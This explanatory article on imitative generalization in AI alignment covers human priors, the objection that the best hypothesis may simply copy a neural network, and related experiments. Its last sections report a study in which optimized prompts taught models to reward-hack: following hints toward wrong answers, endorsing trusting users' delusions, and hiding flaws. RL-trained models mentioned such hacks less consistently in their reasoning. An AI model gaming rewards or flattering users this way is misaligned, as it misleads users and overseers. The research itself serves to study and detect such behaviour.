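Two sets of claims can look the same to someone who checks every statement and every pair of statements, even though one set is impossible. Similar examples exist for larger groups of statements. Geoffrey Irving, Shah and Evan Hubinger studied this problem in 2022. One hope is that any misleading argument about Z has a short rebuttal that a debater could point out, but nobody has proved this. Barnes suggested that people might need to judge only whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, and said she was unsure how serious the obstacle was.

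Finding a good Z may also be too hard. Christiano suggested that people could propose and revise hypotheses while a network learned to imitate them, so that the search would cover only the sorts of changes people make. But developers will probably use ordinary training unless this search is nearly as easy and its result is as accurate. A short Z could give worse predictions than a network trained directly on the data, just as someone who reads a few pages about dogs will classify them less well than someone who has studied the photographs for years. A complete Z might be unreadable. Barnes gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing out everything it has learned as text would be very inefficient, and the reader wouldn't understand it.

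### When the best explanation is another network

The hardest objection is that Z could be a very short instruction to copy the output of a certain large neural network. If the network has learned the training data well, this instruction fits that data extremely well, but people who follow it on new cases are again relying on the network's own generalization.

The human prior is supposed to give such an instruction a low score, but that may not be enough to rule it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people consider the instruction a million times less plausible than a readable guide. Its logarithmic score then starts 13.8 points below the guide's. If the network gives the correct labels 1% more probability than the guide does, the instruction gains about 0.01 points per example and overtakes the guide after about 1,400 examples. On a large dataset, the human prior can therefore lead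 to a readable hypothesis being chosen only if that hypothesis predicts almost exactly as well as the network.

Barnes hoped that if any structure could be extracted from the network and shown to people, a hypothesis that did so would score higher than blind trust. She suggested using an annotated network as Z to make this possible. She said on AXRP that this comes close to the hard problems of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, and that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work, although Christiano was vaguely optimistic.

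Christiano came to think the connection with generalization was closer than his original proposal suggested. In a 2021 discussion, he still described his optimistic plan as "do imitative generalization". But he observed that copying a network is a bad hypothesis because the network generalizes poorly, and that any competitive hypothesis will still have to look quite a lot like a network, so developers need to understand what makes the network a bad hypothesis. He had also moved away from hoping to use another model to represent an enormous Z, and now expected Z to be roughly the size of the network's weights.

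This weakens the proposal as an alternative to trusting networks. People can use a human prior to reject the snow rule because they can read the rule. If Z is a network with billions of weights, they can reject a bad Z only if they understand how it will generalize, which is the problem the prior was supposed to solve.

### Attempts to install or use a human prior

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Sreejan Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to give an agent human biases through language. They first measured a human prior over patterns of red and white squares on a 4-by-4 grid. Each participant saw a grid with one square covered and chose that square's color, assuming a very simple rule had produced the pattern. The next participant received the result with a different square covered. Patterns that came up often in this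 chain were ones people found likely.

For comparison, the researchers trained a small network to predict the covered squares and ran the same process with the network in place of people. The resulting patterns had similar statistics, such as the number of red squares, but lacked the structure that people prefer.

The agents played a game in which they had to uncover all the red squares while uncovering few white ones. An ordinary agent trained only on the human patterns did better on the machine-made patterns, which it had never seen, while people did better on the human patterns. Training on examples that people found natural had not given the agent the human bias.

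The researchers then collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of 500 human patterns. Some people listed squares, while others wrote something like "an axe". While learning the game, the agent now also had to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden pattern:

loss = loss on the game + c × error in predicting the description,

where c sets how much the descriptions count. This agent became better at the human patterns and worse at the machine-made ones, as a more human-like player should. Automatic descriptions that listed the position of every red square did not produce this difference. Short computer programs that reused learned parts did, although no person wrote them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction matters most, since both the human descriptions and these programs use abstract concepts to describe a pattern briefly.

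The experiment shows that human descriptions can change a network's inductive bias, but it is only loosely related to imitative generalization. Nobody judged whether an explanation was plausible, and what the agent learned stayed in its weights, where people couldn't read it. Collecting enough descriptions would also become very expensive for anything much larger than a small grid.

Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, came closer to the proposal by keeping the lessons in text. Their method improves a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task, without changing the model's weights. The model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. A second model reads the attempts and rewards and writes a better prompt. The method repeats this process, keeping the prompts that earn the most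 reward.

The experiments used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favored following the hint. In another, the reward favored agreeing with users' delusions when the users were trusting, but not when they were skeptical. In the third, a model built chains of words and critiqued its own work, and admitting flaws could lower its grade. Prompts that led to frequent reward hacking usually described the hack in plain English. Models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their reasoning.

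The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions to hack. This generally lowered the flawed reward and the rate of hacking, and improved performance on what they intended. A commenter saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no other empirical work on the idea.

| | Imitative generalization | Training with descriptions | Prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
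| Where the lessons are | A readable Z | The agent's weights | A readable prompt |
| How human judgment enters | People judge Z during the search | People describe the patterns | A reader removes bad instructions after the search |
| Who handles new cases | People, then networks that imitate them | The agent | A language model |

Like the proposal, prompt optimization has problems with cost and accuracy. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, although Biddulph and colleagues expect better methods to help.

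The most important difference is that a language model follows the prompt instead of a person, and the model's own prior affects how it responds to the words. After one round of deletions, the remaining text described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. This made it more likely to copy the answer when the hint was a fake grading script. In another case, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. A careful reader might have found both instructions odd, but could not have been sure of their effects from the text alone. And if a model already hacks without instructions, the prompt may never mention hacking. Under Christiano's scheme, people would apply the text to a sample of new cases themselves, so a phrase could affect the labels only through what it meant to them.
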